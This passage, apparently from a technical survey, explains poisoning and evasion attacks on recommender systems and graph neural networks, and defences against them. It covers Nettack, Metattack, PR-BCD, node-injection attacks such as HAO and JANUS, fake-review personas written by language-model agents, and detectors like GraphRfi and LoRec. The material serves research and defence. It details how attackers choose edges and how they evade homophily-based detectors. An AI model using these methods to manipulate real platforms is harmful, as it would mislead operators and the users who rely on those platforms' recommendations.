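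Swarup and colleagues tested TH-GNN on five attacks, including Agent4SR, in which a language-model agent invents a persona and writes reviews to match. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged users who are fake) with recall (the share of fake users who are flagged) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Against Agent4SR, TH-GNN averaged 0.825, compared with 0.716 for *SemanticShield* (2025), an earlier detector that uses a language model.

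### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 1% of a site's 100,000 users are fake. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real users. An operator who deletes everyone flagged removes 900 fakes and 1,980 real users. Although the detector's error rates sound low, more than two thirds of the deleted accounts are real.

The result depends heavily on how common fake users are. If 30% of users were fake, the same detector would remove 27,000 fake users and only 1,400 real ones. If 0.1% were fake, the limit Mao and colleagues set for their IndirectAD attack, it would remove 90 fake users and 1,998 real ones. If 1% were fake, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for nine in ten removed users to be fake.

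An operator could keep the flagged accounts open and just leave their histories out of training. But a system like LightGCN learns about a user only from that user's edges, so a real user flagged by mistake would no longer get personalized recommendations.

The same arithmetic makes TH-GNN's scores hard to interpret. Swarup and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 4.5% against Agent4SR. In their hardest tests, which had five fakes per 1,000 real users, a rate of 4.5% would mean 45 false alarms for every five fakes. Even a detector that caught all five would have an F1 of only 0.18, and an F1 of 0.8 would require a false-alarm rate of 0.25% or less. Either the true rate was far below 4.5%, or the high average score comes from tests with a larger share of fakes.

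### Training a detector with the recommender

Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2020), in *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection*, proposed reducing the weight of suspicious users instead of deleting them. Their system, GraphRfi, trains a recommender and a fraud detector together:

1. Each user starts with a list of behavioural features, such as how varied the ratings are, how many days separate the first from the last, and how many readers found the user's reviews helpful. A GNN combines these with information from the items the user rated.
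2. The recommender predicts the ratings that the user has already given. The average squared error of these predictions becomes one more feature, on the theory that genuine users are more predictable than fraudsters.
3. A classifier made of decision trees takes all of this and estimates $p_u$, the probability that user $u$ is fake. It learns from users whom the operator has already labelled.
4. The recommender multiplies each user's contribution to its training loss by $1 - p_u$.

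The two parts minimise a joint loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,i) \in E} (1-p_u)\,(\hat{r}_{ui} - r_{ui})^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fraud}}$$

$E$ is the set of ratings, $r_{ui}$ and $\hat{r}_{ui}$ are the real and predicted ratings, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fraud}}$ is the classifier's loss on the labelled users, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

Coupling the recommender and the classifier can help both, but it can also amplify mistakes. A genuine user with unusual tastes is hard to predict, so the classifier may raise $p_u$. The recommender then gives that user's ratings less weight and predicts them even worse, which makes the user look more suspicious. The opposite happens with a fake user whose ratings are easy to predict, because the low error increases the weight of those ratings, which lowers the error further. The labels limit these effects only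 for users who resemble the labelled ones.

In its original tests, GraphRfi detected fraudsters with an F1 of 0.990 on Yelp and 0.976 on Amazon film and TV reviews, but 30% of the users in both datasets were fraudsters. The Yelp precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, so if only 1% of users were fake, about a third of the users it flagged would be real.

Zhang and colleagues labelled Amazon users as fraudulent if fewer than 30% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful" votes, and they list the ratio of helpful votes among the classifier's features. The classifier may therefore have been given the quantity that defined its labels, which could also have inflated the Amazon score. Moreover, a user who writes unhelpful reviews is not necessarily fake.

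GraphRfi's rating error on Yelp was 0.8% lower than ordinary matrix factorisation's when the training data included none of the dataset's fraudsters, and 15.5% lower when it included all of them. These tests did not measure how often a promoted item reached users' recommendation lists.

### Training against worst-case shifts

Adversarial training doesn't require the operator to identify anyone. Fake users do their damage by shifting the embeddings that the recommender learns, so the operator trains the recommender to work well even when its embeddings shift. The standard version, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), minimises

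$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\Theta + \Delta)$$

where $\Theta$ contains the user and item embeddings, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss, and $\Delta$ is the shift of size at most $\epsilon$ that hurts recommendations most. SharpAP, the attack described in the previous section, applies the same idea to the attacker's surrogate.

APR allows the same size of shift for every user. In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that this is wasteful because a typical attack affects only a minority of users. A shift large enough to protect the vulnerable users can spoil recommendations for everyone else.

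They checked users' lists every 30 rounds of training for signs of who was vulnerable. Few users were affected at every check, but those whose histories the model fitted closely were more likely to be affected. This is probably because a model that learns every pattern in a user's history also learns the false links that lead to the target. Vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT) therefore replaces $\epsilon$ with a limit for each user, designed to be larger for users whom the model currently fits well.

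The tests used a budget of 1% and five unpopular target items that reached nobody's top 50 without an attack. The attacker did not know the model. Besides the random and bandwagon attacks, the tests included two optimised ones: DP, which Huang and colleagues designed for deep-learning recommenders, and Rev, the RevAdv attack from the previous section. The figures below are for LightGCN and give the average share of real users who had a given target in their top 50:

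| Dataset | Attack | No defence | GraphRfi | APR | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | Random | 0.234% | 0.099% | 0.090% | 0.089% |
| Gowalla | Bandwagon | 0.639% | 0.710% | 0.332% | 0.259% |
| Gowalla | DP | 0.231% | 0.228% | 0.190% | 0.141% |
| Gowalla | Rev | 0.718% | 0.564% | 0.655% | 0.456% |
| Yelp2018 | Random | 0.381% | 0.434% | 0.291% | 0.082% |
| Yelp2018 | Bandwagon | 1.286% | 0.958% | 1.052% | 0.694% |
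| Yelp2018 | DP | 0.451% | 0.581% | 0.370% | 0.365% |
| Yelp2018 | Rev | 1.761% | 1.597% | 1.139% | 0.927% |

VAT reduced exposure in every row, by between 19% and 78%. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure, a 21.53% reduction, compares VAT with the best rival defence, not with no defence. Much of the attack's effect remains, though. Under the Rev attack on Yelp2018, VAT reduced the number of users who saw a given target from about 560 to about 290.

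GraphRfi made results worse in three of the eight rows. Its classifier was trained on random-attack profiles, so weak results against other attacks are unsurprising, but one of the three rows was a random attack. A denoising defence, which discards clicks that look out of character for the user, gave the best result of all against the random attack on Yelp2018 (0.058%). It failed more badly than GraphRfi under Rev, where it more than tripled exposure, to 5.965%.

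VAT did not measurably reduce recommendation quality. Zhang and colleagues held back some of the items that users had really chosen and measured the share that the system recovered in its top 20. With matrix factorisation and no attack, VAT raised this share from 11.35% to 13.42% on Gowalla, with smaller gains on Yelp2018 and on MIND, a news dataset. Most of the Gowalla gain probably comes from adversarial training in general, since APR alone reached 13.06%. Training against shifts discourages the model from fitting its data too closely, which helps even without an attack. The quality results do not cover LightGCN.

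Zhang and colleagues also tested VAT against an adaptive version of the DP attack on matrix factorisation. Exposure was 0.033% with VAT, 0.049% with the best rival defence and 0.201% with no defence. VAT's figure was slightly higher than the 0.028% under the ordinary attack, so their statement that VAT did better against the adaptive attack is true only of its lead over rival defences. They did not adapt Rev, the strongest attack on LightGCN, because it depends closely on the loss function. These results are encouraging, but one adapted attack is a weak test of how VAT would fare against a determined attacker.

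### Using a language model to judge histories

Earlier in 2024, much the same team objected in *LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) that adversarial training prepares a model for attackers who want to make recommendations worse in general, whereas most attackers want to promote an item and may leave overall quality almost unchanged. Detectors learn what known fakes look like, so they miss new kinds. LoRec tries to fix this with a language model's general knowledge of what a suspicious history looks like.

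LoRec works with sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of earlier ones. It trains a second model, the calibrator, alongside the recommender to estimate $p_u$. The calibrator takes as input the user's items and the recommender's predictions for them. The language model, from the Llama 2 family, is given the same history as text, with item titles and categories, and asked whether the user is likely to be a fraudster. LoRec converts the language model's output into a list of numbers and trains the calibrator so that its summary of the user resembles that list.

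The calibrator also needs examples of fake users, so Zhang and colleagues supplied bandwagon profiles equal in number to 10% of the users. They labelled everyone else genuine, including any fakes already in the data. Because some of those labels are wrong, LoRec adjusts weights gradually. After each round, users whose $p_u$ is above average lose a point, and the other users share those points. Each user's weight in training rises or falls with this running score, so one mistaken judgement does little harm.

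On Amazon video-game reviews, with a 1% budget and five unpopular targets, the share of users with a given target in their top 50 was as follows:

| Attack | No defence | GraphRfi | Language model only | LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.889% | 0.819% | 0.303% | 0.068% |
| Bandwagon | 0.904% | 0.895% | 0.235% | 0.105% |
| DP | 0.458% | 0.506% | 0.319% | 0.103% |
| Rev | 0.858% | 0.950% | 0.432% | 0.080% |

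Across this dataset and two others, LoRec reduced exposure by between 77% and 98%. The results for DP and Rev are more impressive than the bandwagon rows, because the calibrator had trained on the bandwagon attack but not on the other two. Removing the language model's contribution weakened the defense more against DP than against bandwagon, which supports the idea that general knowledge helps with unfamiliar attacks. LoRec hardly changed ordinary recommendations. On MIND without an attack, the top-10 hit rate was 11.33% with LoRec and 11.29% without it.

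These reductions are larger than VAT's, but the two sets of tests used different recommenders and mostly different data. Zhang and colleagues say that extending LoRec beyond sequential recommenders raises further difficulties. The later VAT tests applied the version of LoRec that relies on the language model alone to LightGCN on MIND. It cut exposure by about 30% under the random and bandwagon attacks and made no difference under DP, while VAT did better against all three.

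LoRec was not tested against an attacker who knew about the defence. Zhang and colleagues prove that fake users lose weight on average, but the proof assumes that the calibrator gives them a higher average $p_u$ than real users. If an attacker could reverse that order, the same mechanism would give the fake users extra weight.

### Fake users that look less suspicious than real ones

Another detector produced the same kind of reversal. Mao and colleagues tested their IndirectAD profiles against Catch the Black Sheep, a 2015 method that starts from a few suspicious actions and spreads suspicion through the graph. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real user, never exceeded 0.22. Guessing gives 0.5, so the detector usually rated fakes as less suspicious than real users. An operator could reverse the scores, but would first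 have to know which attack was under way.

They then built a simple detector to exploit a weakness of IndirectAD, which pairs the target and trigger in every fake profile. The detector scores each profile by how often its pairs of items occur together across the site. At a 0.1% budget, its AUC was 0.72. When only 30% of the fakes contained both items, the AUC fell to 0.61, about the same as for an ordinary injection attack, but the hit rate fell by 45%. These figures are rough because the data contained only about ten fake accounts, but they suggest that a detector can limit an attack even when attackers evade it, since hiding the pattern weakens the promotion.

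Attackers can also plan their attacks to evade detection, as Yang and colleagues did with RAGAN. A defence that has stopped a fixed list of attacks may fail against the next one, which is why researchers have worked on provably robust recommenders such as *PORE* (2023).

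## How do a few false edges mislead a graph neural network?

A GNN uses a node's neighbours as evidence about the node, so an attacker can change a prediction by changing who the neighbours are. Suppose that a node and its two neighbours each carry the score +1, and that a model classifies the node by the sign of the mean. The mean is +1, so the node falls in the positive class. An attacker now links it to two other nodes that each carry −2:

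$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 - 2 - 2}{5} = -0.2$$

The node moves to the negative class, although its own score and its real neighbours' scores have not changed. Deleting edges would have had no effect here, because the node would still have a mean of +1 without its two real neighbours.

Nodes with more neighbours are harder to flip. If a node has $d$ real neighbours at +1, then $k$ false ones at −2 make the mean negative only when $2k > d + 1$. Flipping a node with two real neighbours takes two false edges, and flipping one with 20 takes 11.

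The extreme scores also help the attacker. *Devil's Hand* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a type of system in which an attacker can choose such scores freely. Users add random noise to their data before sending it, to protect their privacy, and the server averages each user's data with the neighbours' data to cancel out the noise. A fake user can send the most extreme values that the noise could have produced. The attack uses one link from such a user to each target.

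In most research on false edges, the attacker has to work with existing nodes. The GNN also has learned weights, so it isn't obvious which of the thousands of possible edges would do the most damage.

### Nettack: changing one node's class

Nettack, an attack that Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced, picks edges for a single target node $v$. It plans them on a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear step between the layers. The surrogate's scores for every node and class are then just

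$$\hat{A}^2 X W$$

where $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ is the GCN's weighted adjacency matrix and $W$ is a single matrix of weights. The attacker trains $W$ on the clean graph and then keeps it fixed. If $c_0$ is the target's original class, the attacker wants to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_0}\,[\hat{A}^2 X W]_{vc} - [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{vc_0}$$

This is the lead of the best wrong class over the original one. Once it is positive, the surrogate gets the target wrong. The attack is a greedy search:

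1. List every edge that the attacker could add or remove, and every feature that the attacker could switch on or off.
2. Calculate $\mathcal{L}_s$ after each of these changes.
3. Make the change with the highest value, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Step 2 is practical to compute because only nodes within two links of the target affect its score. Flipping one edge changes few of the relevant entries of $\hat{A}^2$, and a short formula updates each of them without recomputing the rest. Using gradients would take even less computation, but Zügner and colleagues found edges for which the gradient had the wrong sign, because an edge can only be added or removed, not changed by a small amount.

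Nettack is also designed to keep its changes inconspicuous. It rejects any edge that would measurably change the graph's degree distribution under a strict statistical test. It can delete any word from a paper's features, but it can add only words that often occur alongside those already there. With this limit on added words, the attack used words like "bayesian" and "inference" in papers on neural networks, instead of tampering with words like "david".

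The tests used two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. For each random split of the data there were 40 target nodes, all of which the surrogate had classified correctly. The budget was the target's degree plus two. After each attack, Zügner and colleagues trained a fresh GCN on the altered graph, so these are poisoning results. The table gives the share of targets that the GCN still classified correctly:

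| Dataset | No attack | Random edges to other classes | Nettack, through neighbours only | Nettack, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 90% | 61% | 67% | 1% |
| Citeseer | 88% | 60% | 62% | 2% |
| PolBlogs | 93% | 36% | 86% | 6% |

The random attack did the most damage on PolBlogs, probably because that dataset has only two classes, so every false edge supports the same wrong answer. On Cora-ML, random edges split their influence among six wrong classes.

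The attacker in these tests knew the whole graph. In another test on Cora, the direct attack still did substantial damage when the attacker could see only the tenth of the graph closest to the target. For the attack through neighbours, the attacker needed to see about three quarters of the graph.

### Metattack: damaging the whole model

Nettack does not account for the effect of false edges on training, so it relies on the damage surviving when the operator retrains the model. Metattack, the untargeted attack from Zügner and Günnemann, does account for that effect. Developers often tune a setting such as the learning rate by measuring how a small change to it would affect the trained model. Metattack tunes the graph in the same way, but to make the model worse.

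The attacker trains the linear surrogate for $T$ steps of gradient descent, starting from random weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \nabla_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Every step depends on $A$, so the final weights do too. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ be the model's error on the unlabelled nodes, measured against labels that the attacker has guessed with another model. Its sensitivity to the graph has two parts:

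$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

The first part is an edge's direct effect on the messages that nodes receive at prediction time, as in the averaging example. The second is its effect on the weights, which the attacker finds by working back through all $T$ training steps. Their sum is called the meta-gradient.

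Each pair of nodes $(u, v)$ then gets the score

$$S(u,v) = (1 - 2a_{uv})\,\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}}{da_{uv}}$$

where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the two are linked and 0 if not. The factor in brackets reverses the sign for existing edges, since the attacker can only remove those. The attacker flips the highest-scoring pair that satisfies the limits on degrees, then trains a new surrogate on the altered graph and repeats the process for the next edge.

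With a budget of 5% of the edges, the error rates of a GCN trained on the poisoned graph were:

| Dataset | Edges changed | No attack | Random changes (DICE) | Gradient without the training effect | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | about 399 | 16.6% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 24.5% |
| Citeseer | about 188 | 28.5% | 28.9% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| PolBlogs | about 836 | 6.4% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 22.5% |

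On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignored the links altogether.

The fifth column shows how much of the damage comes through training. When the attacker left out the second part of the gradient, the attack achieved almost nothing on the two citation networks. Zügner and Günnemann also changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges and gave the poisoned graph to a model with clean weights, and its accuracy barely fell. A model with poisoned weights got only about half of the nodes right, even on the clean graph. So unlike the edges in the averaging example, Metattack's edges do little harm at prediction time but make the model learn bad weights.

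Metattack depends more than Nettack on seeing the graph. Zügner and Günnemann repeated it with an attacker who saw 30% of the nodes and could change 10% of the edges. The GCN's error on Cora-ML rose to 21.2%, but on Citeseer it was 28.7%, which is no real change. (A second kind of GNN did get worse on Citeseer, from 28.3% to 31.4%.)

### Which edges and which nodes

Successful attacks mostly add edges, and mostly between nodes of different classes. Metattack's changes on Cora-ML divided up as follows:

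| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edges added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edges removed | 15.3% | 3.9% |

This is expected under homophily, since a link between papers on different subjects is misleading evidence. A 2026 survey, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, also reports that attacks concentrate on edges between dissimilar nodes. Some defences therefore remove or discount such edges.

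But joining dissimilar nodes is not enough to make an edge damaging. DICE, the random attack in the Metattack table, adds links only between classes and removes them only within classes. It has access to the true labels and Metattack doesn't, yet it did far less harm. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack's edges with ordinary ones on the degrees of the nodes they joined, how far apart those nodes had been, and how central the edges were. They found only a slight tendency to join distant nodes with few links, and left open what made the edges so destructive.

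The best recent evidence on which nodes are exposed comes from *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026). In more than 453,000 experiments, they compared six published attacks with a simple baseline that picks edges from nodes' degrees and features and needs no surrogate. They tuned each GNN before attacking it, as an operator would. With a budget of one edge, the stronger attacks made a retrained GCN misclassify about a third of the target nodes on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, a larger citation network. The baseline caused 10% to 16% to be misclassified. With five edges, the attacks reached about 70% on Cora and Citeseer.

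Nodes with many neighbours were much safer. The attacks flipped only 5% to 28% of the highest-degree targets, even though the models had no defence. Such nodes fared worse in the Nettack tests, where the GCN got only 5% of targets with 100 or more links right. This is because Nettack could make at least 102 changes to each of those nodes, whereas Ngo and colleagues allowed at most five.

Ngo and colleagues argue that GNNs look more fragile than they are because most papers copy Nettack's way of choosing targets. Nettack takes the ten nodes that the model classifies most confidently, the ten it classifies least confidently and 20 at random, and few of these are likely to have many links. The objection is fair for well-connected nodes, but it is less reassuring for applications such as fraud detection, where a new account has few links and may be the one the operator needs to classify.

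Their results also show that Nettack depends heavily on homophily. They tested two networks, Squirrel and Chameleon, in which linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. With one edge, Nettack flipped just 3% of a GCN's targets on Squirrel after retraining, while the best attack flipped 70%. One edge did more harm on these two networks (34%) than on the three citation networks (28%), averaged over all the attacks and undefended models.

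### Attacks on large graphs

Metattack calculates a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) calculate that just storing a table of all the pairs would take 115 gigabytes for OGB-arXiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, and 24 terabytes for a graph of 2.4 million products.

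Their attack, PR-BCD, avoids the full table by considering a random sample of pairs at a time:

1. Draw a block of $b$ pairs at random and give each a probability of being flipped, starting at zero.
2. Adjust the probabilities by gradient to increase the model's error, then scale them back so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget.
3. Keep the promising pairs, discard those with a probability of zero and draw new ones in their place. If too few are at zero, discard the lowest-ranked half of the block.
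4. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs and refine the probabilities of the remaining ones.
5. Use the final probabilities to draw a set of flips that fits the budget.

Memory now grows with $b$ instead of with the number of pairs. The attack never examines most possible edges, but it only needs to find enough good ones, even if they aren't the best. On small graphs, it did about as well as an attack that considered every pair.

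Geisler and colleagues also found that earlier untargeted attacks wasted much of their budget. These attacks maximised the model's average training-style loss, which can keep rising as the model becomes more confident about nodes that it already gets wrong. Accuracy doesn't fall any further when that happens. PR-BCD instead maximises

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c \neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\Big)$$

for each node, where $z_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ and $c^*$ is the true class. This function is steepest where the two scores are nearly equal and flattens out on either side, so the attack concentrates on nodes that are close to flipping. On common datasets, the better loss functions could double an attack's strength.

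The main results are for evasion. On the graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a model that ignores edges. Geisler and colleagues also attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million papers. With up to a quarter as many edge changes as the target node had edges, these attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against an undefended model. The attacks on every node at once used full knowledge of a GNN to choose which edges to change.

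Only one set of their main experiments covers poisoning, and its largest graph is OGB-arXiv. In those experiments, they chose edges with an evasion attack, added them to the graph and retrained the model. With a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, retraining raised the attack's success rate on a GCN from 38% to 46% on Cora-ML but lowered it from 92% to 82% on OGB-arXiv. We therefore can't safely assume that an evasion result on a very large graph would carry over to poisoning, or that it would weaken.

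The 2026 benchmark suggests that such attacks remain difficult to carry out. Ngo and colleagues gave each attack up to 120 hours on a cluster of modern graphics processors, but could fully evaluate only PR-BCD, the simple baseline and SGA on OGB-arXiv. SGA, a targeted attack from *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), reduces computation by using only a small part of the graph around the target. With five edges per target and retraining, SGA flipped 59% of a GCN's targets, while PR-BCD and the baseline each flipped 39%.

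PR-BCD did much worse here than in its original tests, probably because it selected its edges using a surrogate instead of the real model, its budget no longer grew with the target's degree, and a fifth of the targets were chosen for having the most links. An attacker who has to guess the model should expect results closer to these.

### Graph transformers

Graph transformers are a newer type of model in which every node can use information from every other node, not just its neighbours. These models still need data on which nodes are linked. Many designs supply it through positional encodings, extra numbers that describe a node's place in the graph, such as its distance from other nodes.

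These encodings hinder gradient-based attacks. The Graphormer model, for example, looks up one list of numbers for nodes of degree 3 and another for nodes of degree 4, with nothing in between, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, solved this by blending the two lists, so that a node of degree 3.4 gets 60% of the first and 40% of the second. The blended model gives the same answers as the original on any real graph and also has gradients.

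They adapted their attacks to five transformers in this way and found some of the models very fragile. On two datasets for detecting fake news, where the model classifies a whole graph, attacks that added nodes and changed 2% of the edges could halve accuracy. Some transformers did worse than ordinary GNNs. These models had seemed safe partly because they were tested with attacks that didn't suit them.

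All of these were evasion attacks by an attacker who knew everything about the model, so they don't show what happens to a transformer trained on a poisoned graph. Metattack's results give some reason for caution, because its edges did most of their harm through training and very little at prediction time.

Other recent models use a language model to turn each node's text into features for a GNN. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) studies attacks on these models, focusing on false edges because they have proved more effective than false features. Better features could in principle help against false edges, since they give the model evidence that doesn't depend on the edges.

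### Are the budgets realistic?

Suppose a paper cites two others, both about neural networks, and an attacker adds four links to papers on learning theory. If a GNN then classifies the paper as theory, its answer is arguably correct for the altered graph. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that the same is true of many published attacks. In image recognition, researchers call a change adversarial only if a person would still see the same object. Graphs are hard to check by eye, so researchers count the changed edges instead.

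Gosch and colleagues measured the problem on synthetic graphs with two classes and about as many links per node as Cora. They had written the rules that generated the graphs, so they could calculate which class was really more likely for any node, before and after an attack. They then linked each test node to nodes of the other class:

| Edges added to the node | Nodes whose most likely class changed |
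|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 25.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 66.6% |
| Its degree plus two (Nettack's budget) | 99.4% |

The features in these graphs were only moderately useful. The best possible classifier got 68% of nodes right from features alone and 92% from features and edges together. When features alone gave 99% accuracy, changes within Nettack's budget altered the most likely class of only 9% of nodes.

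Nettack's test of the degree distribution doesn't solve this. Gosch and colleagues point out that an attacker could rewire an entire graph without changing any node's degree, by repeatedly swapping the ends of two edges. Budgets for the whole graph are looser still. On a version of Cora with 5,278 edges, a 5% budget allows 263 changes, and the attacker can use many of them on one node. Such budgets are still standard, and *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), a paper on defences, uses one.

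The criticism also applies to robustness scores, because a model that never changes its answer looks perfectly robust even if the evidence has changed completely. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. For a GCN on graphs with weak features, it made up 30% of the robustness that a conventional test would measure against a mild attack, and 11% against Nettack.

They don't conclude that the attacks are harmless, because the same budgets also allowed changes that fooled a GNN without changing the most likely class. When the attack was strong, conventional robustness and the corrected measure ranked models in the same order.

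How much the criticism matters depends on what the operator wants to know. A paper on neural networks is still about neural networks however many false links it acquires, and a fraudster who fakes connections with honest customers is still a fraudster. In these cases, the wrong prediction does harm even if an ideal classifier would have made the same mistake. A better GNN could not have prevented that mistake using the same graph, so the operator would need better features or some way of checking the edges. If someone hijacks an honest account and uses it to befriend spammers, however, the new links are accurate evidence, and a model that ignored them would be wrong.

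## What can an attacker do by adding new nodes?

The edge attacks in the previous section assume an attacker can link any two papers, which in practice would mean changing someone else's reference list. It is much easier to add a new node by publishing a paper that cites both, opening an account or putting up a web page.

How easily an attacker can connect a new node depends on the graph. A fake paper can cite any other paper without permission. The standard citation benchmarks ignore the direction of links, so the cited paper receives a message from the fake one. On a social network, the other person often has to accept a request. He et al., whose Devil's Hand attack uses fake accounts, expect some real users to accept because they want more social influence.

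An attacker who adds a node also chooses its features, whereas an attacker who only adds edges has to use the features of existing nodes. In a poisoning attack, the attacker may be able to choose the new node's label too.

### From poisoning to evasion

NIPA, an early injection attack, poisons the training graph to make the model perform worse overall. In *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent by trial and error to choose each fake node's links and label. They gave every fake node the average features of the real ones instead of optimising them, so the damage had to come from misleading links and labels. The poisoned graph stayed close to the original on summary statistics such as the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

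NIPA needs too much computation for large graphs, as Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, note. TDGIA, which Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, designed to scale better, is an evasion attack, so the fake nodes arrive after training and their labels don't matter. It has two steps:

1. Score every existing node by how vulnerable its position in the graph makes it, and link the fake nodes to the most vulnerable ones.
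2. Adjust the fake nodes' features by gradient, on a surrogate model, to increase the error.

Most of the injection attacks that followed are also evasion attacks, so their success rates may not carry over to poisoning. Success rates for poisoning attacks may not carry over to evasion either. *JANUS* tested NIPA as an evasion attack with one fake node per target, and the error rate on Cora rose only from 19.1% to 19.7%. This result is weak evidence about NIPA as a poisoning attack, because a fake node with average features and no influence on training has almost no way to change a prediction.

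### More harm, but easier to spot

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares injecting nodes with changing edges. Suppose an edge attacker would link a target $u$ to a distant paper $v$. An injection attacker can instead create a new node $w$, link it to both $u$ and $v$, and set its features so that the effect on $u$ is exactly the same. The injection attacker can then adjust $w$'s features further to do more damage. Chen and colleagues use this argument to prove that the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best edge attack, with an equal or smaller budget.

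The proof covers evasion on a linear GNN. It also counts one new node the same as one changed edge, although $w$ brings two edges and a full row of features. Part of injection's advantage therefore comes from how the budgets are counted.

The freedom to choose features also makes the attack easier to detect. Chen and colleagues define the homophily of a node $u$ as

$$h_u = \text{sim}\Big(X_u,\; \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\, X_j\Big)$$

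where $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, $N(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours and $d_u$ is its degree. A value near 1 means that a node closely resembles its neighbours. In their analysis, each round of optimisation makes $w$ less like $u$ or leaves the similarity unchanged, because the features that push hardest towards a wrong class are unlike the target's own. The result is a group of nodes with far lower homophily than any in the original graph.

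An operator can exploit this by cutting links between dissimilar nodes. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable similarity cut-off makes injection no more harmful than edge changes, though the proof assumes that a node's features reveal its class exactly. In their experiments, injection attacks had little or no effect on GNNGuard, a GNN that weakens or removes such links. Edge attacks still changed some predictions because they use real papers, whose features the attacker has not made extreme.

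Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker a remedy, the Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO). It adds the fake nodes' homophily to the attacker's goal:

$$\min_{\hat{G}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) - \frac{\lambda}{|V_{\text{fake}}|} \sum_{w \in V_{\text{fake}}} h_w$$

$V_{\text{fake}}$ is the set of fake nodes, and $\lambda$ controls how much damage the attacker gives up to make them resemble their neighbours. A fixed similarity limit would not work because unconstrained optimisation would push every fake node past it, and the attacker would have to discard them all. In tests with 38 defence models on six datasets, attacks with HAO got past the homophily-based defences and did more damage than earlier injection attacks.

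Some injection attacks don't need this remedy. Foth and colleagues attacked fake-news detectors by adding real users from other graphs with their features unchanged. Homophily did not fall noticeably, and for some models larger attack budgets raised it. No attacked graph had lower homophily than the least homophilous training graph, so a simple homophily threshold would have missed them all. Injected nodes are detectable mainly because attackers optimise their features.

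### One fake node with one link

The latest injection attacks try to change a prediction by adding one fake node with one link. JANUS and TIRBA (from *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*) are black-box evasion attacks that query the trained model and use reinforcement learning to find features that raise the model's error.

TIRBA queries the model to find the target's second most likely class, then steers the fake node's features towards the average features of that class. It can also learn where to place further links. Its main results allow only one link, which must go to the target, so they depend on the choice of features alone.

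JANUS does more to hide the fake node. One part of its loss keeps the node's features close to those of well-connected real nodes near the target. Another part uses a second network, trained to tell altered graphs from real ones, to push the attack towards links that look natural.

The table shows the share of nodes that a two-layer GCN misclassified, with TDGIA as a common point of comparison:

| Dataset | No attack (JANUS tests) | TDGIA | JANUS | No attack (TIRBA tests) | TDGIA | TIRBA |
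|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.1% | 31.2% | 60.7% | 19.8% | 28.6% | 63.8% |
| Citeseer | 25.1% | 44.2% | 66.9% | 31.6% | 41.2% | 74.0% |
| Cora-ML | 14.4% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 21.5% | 25.8% | 58.9% |
| PubMed | 21.9% | 70.9% | 89.5% | 23.7% | 70.0% | 88.8% |

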